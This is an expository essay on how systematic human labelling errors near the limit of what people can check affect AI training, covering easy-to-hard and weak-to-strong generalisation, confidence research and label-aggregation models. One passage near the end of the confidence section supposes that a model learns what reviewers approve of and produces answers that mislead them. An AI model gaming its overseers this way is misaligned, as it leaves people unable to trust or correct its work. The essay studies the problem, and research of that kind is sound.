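# Systematically wrong human labels near the limit of what people can check

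## The clean easy-to-hard experiment and the case it leaves out

People train AI models partly by labelling examples, such as by marking an answer right or wrong, picking the better of two replies, or writing out a solution for the model to copy. Some labels are mistaken, and a mistake is systematic when someone who knew the problem or the labeller could have predicted it. For instance, a reviewer who approves every program that passes its tests will approve all the programs whose bugs the tests miss. Such mistakes matter most near the limit of what people can check, because labellers are least likely to notice them there. AI safety researchers study the problem because they expect people to keep grading the work of future systems even when no one can grade it reliably.

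Labels enter during fine-tuning. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way but doesn't reliably use it to answer questions correctly. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that teaches it to do so. The trainer collects questions and gives each one a label, the answer that will count as right. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a loss function turns the result into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.3 it is 1.20. An algorithm then adjusts each of the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch of questions.

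In that procedure, the loss falls when the model agrees with the label, even if the label is wrong. Training therefore depends on an overseer who can judge the answers. The overseer is the person whose labels, demonstrations or judgements train the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on the overseer in the same way, because the overseer rates the model's own answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings.

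The limit of checkability is the range of difficulty in which an overseer can no longer reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Overseers reach it sooner than one might think. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who have a physics PhD or are studying for one can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers.

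### Training below a cutoff and testing above it

Researchers can't directly score a model on problems too hard for people to check, because scoring requires correct answers that nobody has. They usually simulate this situation using problems whose correct answers (the ground truth) they do have. They rank the problems by difficulty, choose a cutoff, and fine-tune the model only on the problems below it, with correct labels. They withhold the labels above the cutoff during training, as if no overseer could have supplied them, and then use them to score the model on the hard problems. This setup is the clean difficulty split, and the model's performance on the hard problems is its easy-to-hard generalisation.

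The score needs two reference points. One is the same model with no training on the task at all. The other is the model after training on correctly labelled hard problems, which shows how much it could have done with ideal supervision. Hase and colleagues combine the three into a ratio, the supervision gap recovered:

(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test problems after training on easy data, hard data or no data. A value of 1 means that training on easy data improved accuracy as much as training on hard data, and 0 means that it didn't improve accuracy.

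The four datasets were ARC (school science questions), a subset of MMLU covering high-school and college science and mathematics, StrategyQA (yes/no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8k (mathematical word problems). Difficulty has no single meaning, so Hase and colleagues used seven measures of it: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how badly smaller models did. These measures agreed only loosely. The main model was Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. In the main runs, its prompt included just eight or ten worked examples, a technique called in-context learning that doesn't change the model's parameters. Other runs changed parameters using 160 training examples.

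Easy data closed between 70% and 100% of the gap. The results on hard test questions, with 95% confidence intervals, were these:

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC | expert rating 1 | expert rating 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| ARC | simplest thinking skills | most complex skills | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU subset | high school | college | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
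| StrategyQA | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

The finding is solid for ARC by school grade, but for StrategyQA the interval for the share of the gap recovered runs from below zero to well above one, so easy data could be useless there. Part of the trouble is that this share is one small difference divided by another. Across the whole MMLU subset, ten randomly chosen examples raised the model's score from 48.3% to 56.8%, so there were fewer than nine points to recover. Easy data also recovered less the further its difficulty was below the test's. When the test was college science, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

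Hase thinks third-grade science examples can help a model with college physics because the model already knew much of the physics and the easy examples drew it out. In the AXRP podcast episode *35 - Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), he described a check with trivially simple questions, such as the colour of the sky, which accounted for roughly half of the benefit. The rest seemed to come from cueing the model into the right subject. He considers the results promising for a model that is already competent and needs steering, provided that questions whose answers researchers secretly know are a fair stand-in for questions people cannot label. He distinguished this from a task that nobody has solved and that pretraining may not have prepared the model for.

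The results on chess were less encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family to predict the first move of the solution to puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle has an Elo rating that rises when human players fail it, and the models trained only on puzzles rated below a cutoff. The cutoffs ranged from 800 to 1300, and most training sets held 50,000 puzzles. Averaged over all test puzzles, the fine-tuned models beat models with no chess fine-tuning, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, beyond anything in the training set. On puzzles rated above 2000, the fine-tuned models did about as well as those without chess fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

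The rating is an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models, because it reflects how hard people find the whole sequence of moves and the models had to produce only the first. The pattern still makes sense. Training on easy puzzles made the models better at easy puzzles, but this improvement came with some loss of performance on the hardest ones.

Burns and colleagues also ran the split on language tasks, where they rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that could consistently get it right. With the number of training examples fixed and every label correct, accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, but large models trained on easy examples often still did well. When they instead had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, training on the easiest 30% or 50% generalised very well, though they warned that noise in those judgements could have made the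 result look better than it was.

### What later experiments changed

The finest-grained test since then is less encouraging than Hase's. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had mostly relied on human ideas of difficulty and had split the data into only two or three groups. They gathered the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and estimated the difficulty of each problem with item response theory, the method that examination boards use to rate questions. In its simplest version, the probability that model *j* solves problem *i* is 1/(1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)), where θ is the model's ability and β is the problem's difficulty, so the probability is one half when the two are equal. They then divided each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time,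 and tested it on the other nine.

Fine-tuning mostly helped on questions close in difficulty to the training data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, models trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring bins, but their performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the gap between training and test difficulty was wide enough, fine-tuning could leave a model scoring lower than before. The pattern held across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

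The two groups were measuring different things, so this does not quite overturn the earlier result. Human difficulty and model difficulty were nearly unrelated in most of the data. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8k and at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Kordi and colleagues read this as a reason to distrust the human measures. For questions about oversight, it is a reason to keep them, because the limit of checkability is a human limit, and a problem too hard for the overseer may be quite ordinary for the model. Their models had also already been instruction-tuned, whereas Llama-2-70b was only pretrained, so there was probably less left for a few easy examples to draw out. Some of their bins were also tiny. The smallest dataset had 756 questions, or about 76 per bin.

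The training method also seems to matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, the copy-the-label procedure described above. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small instances of a procedure improved performance on larger ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. A mixture of difficulties may be better than either extreme. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models practised mathematics under the guidance of a teacher model, and those trained on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

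So labels for easy problems help a lot in some settings but aren't enough in others. Where they aren't enough, a developer has a strong reason to collect labels for the hard problems too, from anyone willing to supply them.

### Noisier labels on the hard problems

Hase and colleagues tested one version of this. They supposed that labellers get p% of easy questions wrong and 2p% of hard ones, and asked which set makes better training data when the test is on hard questions. They based their guess of a doubling on estimated expert accuracy, which is 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal states as input, on either the easy or the hard part of the MMLU subset. Easy data became the better choice once the error rates reached 10% for easy data and 20% for hard data.

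Hase and colleagues give the two error rates but don't explain how they chose which questions to mislabel or which wrong options to use. They most likely flipped labels at random, since a percentage is enough to specify that, whereas a labeller with particular misconceptions would have needed describing, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Each probe was also trained on only easy or only hard questions, so the error rate was the same throughout each training set. The experiment therefore compares amounts of error and doesn't test the effect of error structure, meaning which labels are wrong.

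An invented example shows the difference. A reviewer has to say whether each of 1,000 programs works, and all of them pass their tests. The tests for the 700 short programs catch every bug, so all 700 work and the reviewer labels them correctly. Of the 300 long programs, 200 work and 100 have a bug that the tests miss.

Under the clean difficulty split, the 300 long programs simply have no labels, and the student trains on the 700 short ones.

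Now suppose that the reviewer also labels the long programs and, through tiredness, makes random errors on a third of them, giving 100 wrong labels. The reviewer still labels a long program with a bug "broken" two times in three.

Now suppose instead that the reviewer goes by the tests and approves all 300. That also produces 100 wrong labels, so the overall error rate is again 10%. But now the reviewer labels every long program with a hidden bug "works". This error is systematic. Unlike the tired reviewer's labels, all 1,000 of these labels fit one simple rule, "approve whatever passes its tests", and a capable student can learn it.

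Statisticians call the two ends of this spectrum covariate shift and concept shift. Write *x* for a problem and *y* for its label. When the labels of the hard problems are missing, the student trains on short programs and is tested on long ones. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of *x* differs between training and testing while the relation between *x* and the correct *y* stays the same. The labels the student does see are correct. When the reviewer goes by the tests, the student sees the full range of problems, but "works" means in the training labels that a program passes its tests, whereas the experimenter means that it actually works. This is concept shift, because the relation between *x* and *y* has changed. Strictly speaking, random error also disturbs that relation, but as long as it is not too frequent, the correct label remains the most common one for every kind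 of problem.

Burns and colleagues draw the same distinction. They call the clean split a classic covariate shift problem, describe their own main experiments as closer to concept shift and noisy labels, and leave open which of the two is more relevant to supervising future systems. They introduce their easy-to-hard experiments by pointing out that a labeller who does well on easy examples and badly on hard ones is making a natural kind of systematic error. Oddly, they then train only on correct labels for the easy examples, which removes that error from the training data.

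### Letting a weaker labeller answer everything

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues keep the labeller's mistakes in the training data. A weak supervisor stands in for the human overseer. It can be a smaller model, a synthetic rule or a person working under some handicap, but they mostly used small models fine-tuned on ground truth. The weak supervisor labels a fresh set of problems, and a more capable model, the student, trains on all of those labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor. A third run trains the same strong model on ground truth to show what it could have achieved.

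Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the strong model trained on ground truth 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues typically found about the same PGR on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4.

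PGR is easy to confuse with Hase's ratio, but the two use different baselines. Suppose the strong model in this example would have scored 70% with no training. Measured from there, the student gained 5 of a possible 20 points, or 0.25. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether one thinks the alternative is a person doing the job unaided, as in Burns's version, or the strong model working without supervision. In the AXRP interview, Hase defended the second baseline by arguing that pretrained models sometimes beat laypeople before any training on the task.

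Looking back, he also noticed that the two kinds of training behaved differently. With clean easy labels, his group could fit the data as closely as they liked, and accuracy on hard questions only went up. In the weak-to-strong experiments, stopping training at the right moment seemed to matter. His paper did not analyse this, so it is only an informal observation, but one would expect it if the weak labels contained mistakes that a student model learns by fitting the labels too closely.

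Hase's most useful remark in that interview is about the labeller that the clean split assumes. If the labeller assigns a probability to each of four options, the probabilities are 1, 0, 0 and 0 on an easy question and 0.25 each on a hopeless one. The experimenter sorts the questions by entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are (0 bits in the first case and 2 in the second), and keeps the easy ones. A weak supervisor, by contrast, knows most of the easy answers and a few of the hard ones, and nobody discards the questions it was unsure about.

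All of this works if the labeller is calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, and Hase says he assumes something like this. If a labeller puts 0.95 on the wrong option of a hard question and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.37 bits. The sorting procedure will then classify the question as easy and pass its wrong label to the student as clean.

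## How people come to give confident wrong answers

Sorting labels by confidence fails when people are sure of wrong answers. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how often this happens, usually by asking general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people. Participants choose an answer and then state the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

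A person is calibrated if 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, 90% of those they give with 90% confidence are right, and so on. Most people fall short of this. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) wrote that people were typically right about 60% of the time when they said they were 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. When people said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, yet they were willing to bet money on these answers.

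Developers can use people's confidence to find wrong labels only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property psychologists call resolution. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) imagines a person who is right 60% of the time and assigns a probability of 0.90 to every right answer and 0.89 to every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but a developer could remove every mistake by discarding the answers rated 0.89. If the same person assigned 0.60 to every answer, they would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence wouldn't help the developer find the mistakes.

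### What happens as questions get harder

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Taken at face value, this "hard-easy effect" implies that overseers would be most overconfident near the limit of what they can check.

Part of the effect is a statistical artefact. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994 that people state their confidence with some random error, which can look like overconfidence. Someone who says 100% can have erred only upwards, so the answers at the top of the scale include some that the person privately held with 90% confidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, add that the ends of the scale limit what researchers can observe. Average confidence can't fall below 50%, so if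 people get half the questions in a set right, any miscalibration counts as overconfidence, and if they get every question right, it can only count as underconfidence.

The other problem is that the proportion of correct answers is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the proportion correct. Suppose that two groups are both 75% confident and would both get 75% right in the long run, but by chance one scores 70% and the other 80%. The first group then seems to have found the questions harder and to be overconfident by five percentage points, while the second seems to be underconfident by five. Chance alone can therefore make overconfidence appear to rise with difficulty, even when neither group is biased.

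Juslin and colleagues then reviewed the studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and divided the samples by how the questions were chosen. In 95 samples, researchers had picked the questions themselves or hadn't explained how they chose them. In the other 35, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world.

| | Picked by researchers | Drawn at random |
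|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Proportion correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

With random questions, overconfidence almost disappeared. A hard-easy effect remained, but it shrank greatly when Juslin and colleagues corrected for the two problems above in data from their own laboratory. Overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy before the corrections and by 0.20 after them, with a margin of error of 0.27, so the true figure could be zero. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the effect should appear and concluded that judges of every type will almost always show it, so researchers can learn little about how people think from finding it.

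I find the first row of the table more worrying than the hard-easy effect itself.

 

People were equally confident, on average, on questions that researchers had picked and on questions drawn at random, but their accuracy was eight points lower on the picked ones. Juslin and colleagues attribute the drop to trick questions, on which knowledge that normally works leads to the wrong answer. People evidently didn't notice that their knowledge was misleading them. Even when the two kinds of question were equally hard, with people getting 65% right on each, they were overconfident by ten points on the picked questions and by five on the random ones. Problems near the limit of what an overseer can check aren't a random sample of everyday experience either, so good calibration on everyday questions is weak evidence that the overseer will be well calibrated on those problems.

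### Questions that mislead people

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) describes the puzzle that led Koriat to the subject. In the 1970s, he asked people to match pairs of opposites in foreign languages, some of which they had never heard of, with their English translations. They guessed right 58.1% of the time, a little better than chance, but they also seemed to know when they had guessed right. Accuracy rose from 54% for the guesses they trusted least to 66% for those they trusted most.

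In a follow-up experiment, Koriat included many words for which most people guess the wrong translation. On those words, people were more confident in their wrong guesses than in their right ones. Their confidence depended on how popular a guess was, and it had seemed to depend on accuracy because the popular guess was usually right.

The 2008 experiment tested this on general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Koriat had chosen some of the questions because they tend to fool people. Afterwards he sorted the questions by how the students had answered, counting an answer as the consensus if at least 28 of the 41 chose it. Chance alone would rarely produce that much agreement.

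| Students' answers | Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on the right answer | 35 | about 80% | about 80% | 0.47 |
| No consensus | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | 0.04 |
| Consensus on the wrong answer | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a student is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. It was negative on the 13 misleading questions, so a developer who kept the more confident labels would have kept a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. Students were also more confident on these questions than on questions that split the group.

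The low accuracy in the last row follows from how Koriat sorted the questions, since a question could enter that row only if at most 13 of the 41 students got it right. The sorting doesn't explain the confidence figures, because he didn't sort by confidence. The reversal is real but fairly small. Among questions with equally large majorities, students were 15.8 points more confident in the majority answer than in the minority answer when the majority was right, and 4.8 points more confident in the majority answer when it was wrong. The better-scoring half of the students showed the same reversal, even though they got 63.4% of all the questions right, against 52.8% for the others.

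The last two rows of the table show two different ways a question can be hard. On the questions without a consensus, students were right about half the time, which is close to chance. Their errors were random, since nobody could have predicted a given student's answer from the question. On the misleading questions, students did much worse than chance, which can happen only if something pulls people towards the wrong answer. Anyone who knows what that is can predict the error, so it is systematic.

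Accuracy alone often doesn't show whether people guessed or were confidently wrong. Hase and colleagues put expert accuracy on GPQA, whose questions have four options, at no more than 72%. Experts would score 72% if they knew about 63% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, or if they knew 72% and confidently chose a tempting wrong option on the other 28%. The guessers' mistakes would be spread across the three wrong options on each question, while the misled experts' mistakes would be concentrated on one.

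The reversal appeared in all 16 experiments that Koriat pooled in 2018, five of them from other laboratories. The tasks included comparing the lengths of lines, recalling sentences and predicting other people's preferences. In five of the 16, researchers had decided which items were misleading without using that experiment's answers, which addresses the concern about sorting items after the fact.

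He also ran a new experiment in which 120 students answered equal numbers of questions that most people get right and questions that most people get wrong. They got 68.6% of the first kind and 31.0% of the second kind right, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 70.0% and 69.8%. Confidence was lowest on questions that about half the students got right, and rose as accuracy moved away from 50% in either direction. Low confidence may therefore be a good sign that an overseer is guessing, but a poor way to find the questions that mislead them.

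### Why the wrong answer feels right

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people answering a question think of several considerations and base their confidence on how consistently these support one answer. People draw these considerations from a largely shared pool.

An invented case shows how this produces the reversal. Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour the wrong answer, and that each person draws five at random and goes with the majority. About 84% of people will then choose the wrong answer. Of those people, 20% will have drawn five considerations that all agree, compared with only 1.5% of the people who choose the right answer. The people who are wrong will therefore feel surer on average, and they won't be able to tell from answering the question that the pool is skewed.

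If confidence works this way, warning people should do little good. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, tested this with 20 students, who saw pairs of lines or shapes and judged which line was longer or which shape was larger. He told them that most people had got some of the pairs wrong and asked them to pick those pairs out. They flagged 53% of the misleading pairs and 51% of the others. The sample was small, but a later experiment with general-knowledge questions gave a similar result.

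Participants seemed able to spot one kind of misleading problem, in which the intuitive answer is wrong and careful reasoning gives the right one. This suggests that a warning could help overseers avoid errors caused by haste but not errors caused by a mistaken belief, since careful reasoning from a mistaken belief still leads to a wrong answer.

The reversal also occurs in reasoning tasks. In *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning*, participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises, which is closer to checking someone's work than answering trivia questions is. Their confidence again correlated negatively with accuracy on the problems that most people got wrong.

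Most of this evidence comes from short questions, often put to students, and experimenters had to search for the misleading ones. Koriat says it is hard to assemble a large set of questions on which people reliably do worse than chance. The experiments therefore show that people can confidently agree on a wrong answer, but not how often experts do so when they review a long proof or program. Misleading cases could become more common if the answers under review come from a model that has learned what reviewers approve of.

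### Mistakes in the labels that train AI

There is less evidence from real training data. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) cites McAleese and colleagues, who in 2024 found flaws in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Such a rating leaves no room for doubt, so these were confident mistakes. The finding doesn't show whether other reviewers would have missed the same flaws.

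Ye and colleagues think that the mistakes small models and people short of time make on complex writing tasks tend to be systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning or social biases. They offer this as a reason to doubt that methods designed for random label errors will work, not as a measurement.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a way to measure it. They split the error in a label into three parts:

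error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ covers whatever makes problem *j* hard or ambiguous for everyone. ρᵢ covers what is particular to annotator *i*, as when someone without medical training rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it. σᵢⱼₜ covers what is particular to occasion *t*, as when a tired annotator gets a question wrong that they answered correctly the day before. Chew and colleagues applied their framework to a dataset in which several people had judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and found evidence of all three.

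A developer can average out σ by asking the same person again, and can average out ρ by asking more people if their personal tendencies differ. Neither method reduces β, because every annotator faces the same problem.

### Why a second annotator may not expose the mistake

Developers often have several people label each problem and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Dawid and Skene published the classic statistical model for combining such labels in 1979. It gives each annotator a table of probabilities. If the task is to judge whether programs work, for example, the table records how often the annotator says "works" when a program works and how often they say it when the program is broken. Nobody knows the true answers, so the procedure starts from a guess, usually the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each annotator's table, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats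 these two steps until the estimates barely change.

For two annotators who label a program *a* and *b*, the model takes the probability of that pair of labels to be

P(a, b) = Σₖ P(k) · P₁(a | k) · P₂(b | k)

where *k* is the true state of the program, working or broken. Multiplying the last two terms is justified only if the annotators err independently once the true state is fixed. In other words, if a program is broken and one reviewer has approved it, that must not make the other reviewer any more likely to approve it.

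The long programs from the earlier example show what happens when this assumption fails. All 300 passed their tests, but 100 had a hidden bug. Suppose first that two tired reviewers each mislabel a third of the 300 programs at random. Then suppose that both reviewers instead judge the programs by whether they pass the tests.

| | Two tired reviewers | Two reviewers who go by the tests |
|---|---|---|
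| Both approve | 100 programs, 11 of them broken | 300 programs, 100 of them broken |
| They disagree | 133 programs | none |
| Both reject | 67 programs, 44 of them broken | none |

When the reviewers are tired, a second opinion helps. A program that one of them approves has a 20% chance of being broken, and a second approval lowers that to 11%. The developer can also recheck the 133 programs on which the reviewers disagree. When the reviewers go by the tests, a program has a 33% chance of being broken whether one or both approve it. For these reviewers, the Dawid-Skene procedure, starting from the majority vote, estimates that every program works and that neither reviewer makes mistakes.

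Two reviewers who work independently can still make the same mistake, because the same feature of a problem can mislead them both. When it does, one reviewer's mistake is a sign that the other is likely to make it too.

Adding more people can even make the majority more likely to be wrong when a question misleads most of them. On Koriat's 13 misleading questions, the average student had a 22.9% chance of being right. If three such people vote on a question, the majority is right about 13% of the time, and if eleven vote, it is right about 2% of the time.

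Later models account for a question's difficulty, but some can't represent a question that misleads competent people. In GLAD, which Chew and colleagues mention, the probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^−ab), where *a* is the annotator's ability and *b*, which is always positive, is how easy the question is. As the question gets harder, *b* approaches zero and the probability approaches one half. It never drops below one half for anyone with positive ability, so in this model competent people never do worse than guessing.

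Letting annotators talk to each other doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2015 experiment that Koriat describes, pairs who discussed their answers did better than individuals on questions that most people get right, but worse on the misleading questions, where discussion also left people more confident in the wrong answer.

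## Why predictable errors are learned and random ones are averaged out

A student trained on partly wrong labels doesn't necessarily repeat the mistakes. It usually sees each problem only a few times, so it learns mostly from what the labels of similar problems have in common. Whether it picks up a mistake depends largely on how often the overseer makes that mistake on problems the student treats as alike.

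### Yes/no labels

Suppose an overseer judges whether programs work. Write *p* for the probability that the correct answer is "yes", given everything the student can tell about the program, and suppose that the overseer flips the correct answer with probability *e*, whatever the program. A "yes" label then appears either because the program works and the overseer got it right, or because it is broken and the overseer got it wrong:

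P(label is "yes") = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as *e* is below one half, this probability rises with *p* and passes one half exactly when *p* does, so the more likely label is always the more likely answer. With the negative logarithm as the loss, the average loss is lowest when the student's probability matches the frequency of the label, so training pushes it towards that frequency. If *e* is 0.2, a student that should be 90% sure of "yes" learns to be 74% sure. It is underconfident but gives the same answer as it would with perfect labels.

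This assumes unlimited data. With few labels, random errors may not average out. If the overseer is wrong at random a third of the time and the student goes by the majority label among 11 programs of the same kind, the majority is right 88% of the time. With 101 programs, that rises to more than 99.9%. Random error therefore mostly increases the number of labels the student needs.

If the error rate varies with the problem, the formula still holds for each kind of problem, with that kind's own *e*. The student's best prediction is wrong wherever *e* exceeds one half, so the student won't learn every predictable mistake. If the overseer approves 40% of the programs with a certain bug, a student that can detect the bug still learns to reject them, but at 60% it learns to approve them. People were wrong about 77% of the time on Koriat's 13 misleading questions, which is well above one half.

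Errors that run in only one direction can matter at lower rates. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves every working program and 40% of broken ones. If a program has probability *p* of working, the reviewer approves it with probability 0.4 + 0.6*p*, which exceeds one half whenever *p* is above one sixth. This makes no difference to a student that can tell for certain whether a program works, but a student that can't will approve any program with more than a one-in-six chance of working.

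In the extreme case, the overseer follows a fixed rule, so *e* is either 0 or 1 for every problem. The labels then define a function that matches the truth on some problems and contradicts it on others. A student that fits this function perfectly reproduces all the overseer's labels, including the wrong ones.

### One hundred mistakes in two places

Suppose an overseer marks 1,000 solutions to math problems as valid or invalid and gets 100 wrong. Of the 1,000 solutions, 800 are easy to check and 200 are hard. Suppose also that the student is ideal, meaning that it can learn to judge the solutions correctly, can learn any simple rule the overseer follows, and sees enough similar solutions for random errors to average out.

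If the 100 mistakes are spread at random over all 1,000 solutions, *e* is 0.1 everywhere and the student learns the right answer to every one.

Now suppose the overseer judges the easy solutions correctly but accepts every hard one that ends in the right number, and that 100 of the hard solutions reach that number by invalid reasoning. The student learns to do the same and accepts those 100 solutions too, so it is right on 90% of all solutions but only 50% of the hard ones.

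The developer could instead throw away the hard labels and train on the 800 easy ones. If the student then judges 75% of the hard solutions correctly, it gets 950 of the 1,000 right.

| Training labels | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, with random mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 1,000, with mistakes that follow the rule | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| The 800 easy ones only | 100% | 75% | 95% |

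Dropping the hard labels gains five points when the mistakes follow the rule and loses five when they are random. The overseer is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, so the developer can't decide whether to drop the labels from the error rate alone. The decision also depends on the student's assumed 75% accuracy on the hard solutions. Kordi and colleagues found that training on easy problems can do little for much harder ones. If the student scored only 50% on the hard solutions, dropping their labels wouldn't help even when the mistakes follow the rule.

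Random mistakes are harmless here because they are spread thinly. If all 100 mistakes fell at random among the 200 hard solutions, *e* would be one half for those solutions, and their labels would carry no information.

### What a student can absorb

An ideal student model can learn any simple rule, but a real one may be able to represent only some of the overseer's mistakes. Suppose a teacher scoring essays adds points for length and marks more harshly late in the day. Both habits are systematic, but a student model that receives only the essays can learn only the bonus for length. It has no access to the time of day, so if the teacher marks the essays in no particular order, the harshness averages out like random error.

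For numerical labels, there is an exact account of this. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat the student as a pretrained network whose internal representation stays fixed while training adjusts a final layer. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. Training selects, from all the functions the student can produce, the one closest to the weak supervisor's labels. They assume that these functions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them also belongs to the set, and that the set contains the truth. Then

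student's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the labels it trained on.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If the student's possible functions are represented as a flat plane, the truth is a point on the plane and the weak supervisor is a point above it. Training moves the student to the point directly below the supervisor, because that is the closest it can get. The three points form a right-angled triangle, and the squared length of its longest side is the supervisor's error. If that error is 5 and the misfit, which is the squared height above the plane, is 4, the student's error is 1. The gain, which is the reduction in error from supervisor to student, is therefore also 4. The gain always equals the misfit on a flat plane, and is at least as large as the misfit for other convex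 sets.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. A developer can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers, but a large misfit is a sign of success only if the student is capable of learning the correct answers. A student that could only give every essay the same score would be useless despite its large misfit.

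A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues drops the assumptions that the student can represent the truth exactly and has unlimited labels. Both changes add error terms to the bound. The term for limited labels shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many. A bound of this kind may be too pessimistic, however.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, measuring misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern classifiers usually violate the convexity assumption. It proves a version that doesn't require convexity or assume that the student can represent the truth, but this version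 has an extra term that can cancel the gain.

If the weak supervisor were trained many times on different samples, each version would make somewhat different mistakes. The extra term is zero when the student matches the average of the supervisors that could have produced it. With squared loss, such a student loses the errors that vary from one supervisor to the next and keeps the errors they all share. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough student matches this average in one regression example.

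In this account, a more capable student doesn't always perform better. It needs to be able to represent the truth, but being able to represent the supervisor's mistakes only makes it perform worse.

### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

If a student filters out some errors and keeps others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for several supervisors and a student that may be unable to represent the whole truth. Write *f* for the truth and *g* for the supervisor's error. Let *P* pick out the part of a function that the student can represent and *Q* the part it can't, and let ‖·‖² be the average squared size. Then

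supervisor's error = ‖Pg‖² + ‖Qg‖²

student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pg‖²

The student's error includes all of ‖Pg‖², from the part of the label error the student can represent, and none of ‖Qg‖², from the part it can't. It also includes ‖Qf‖², from the part of the truth the student can't represent, which would remain even with perfect labels.

The paper's simplest example compares two cases. In both, the supervisors have an average error of 5, made up of a component of 4 and a component of 1, and the student's own blind spot adds 2 to its error.

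| | Student can't represent the large component | Student can represent the large component |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' average error | 5 | 5 |
| Error the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Error from its blind spot | 2 | 2 |
| Student's average error | 3 | 6 |

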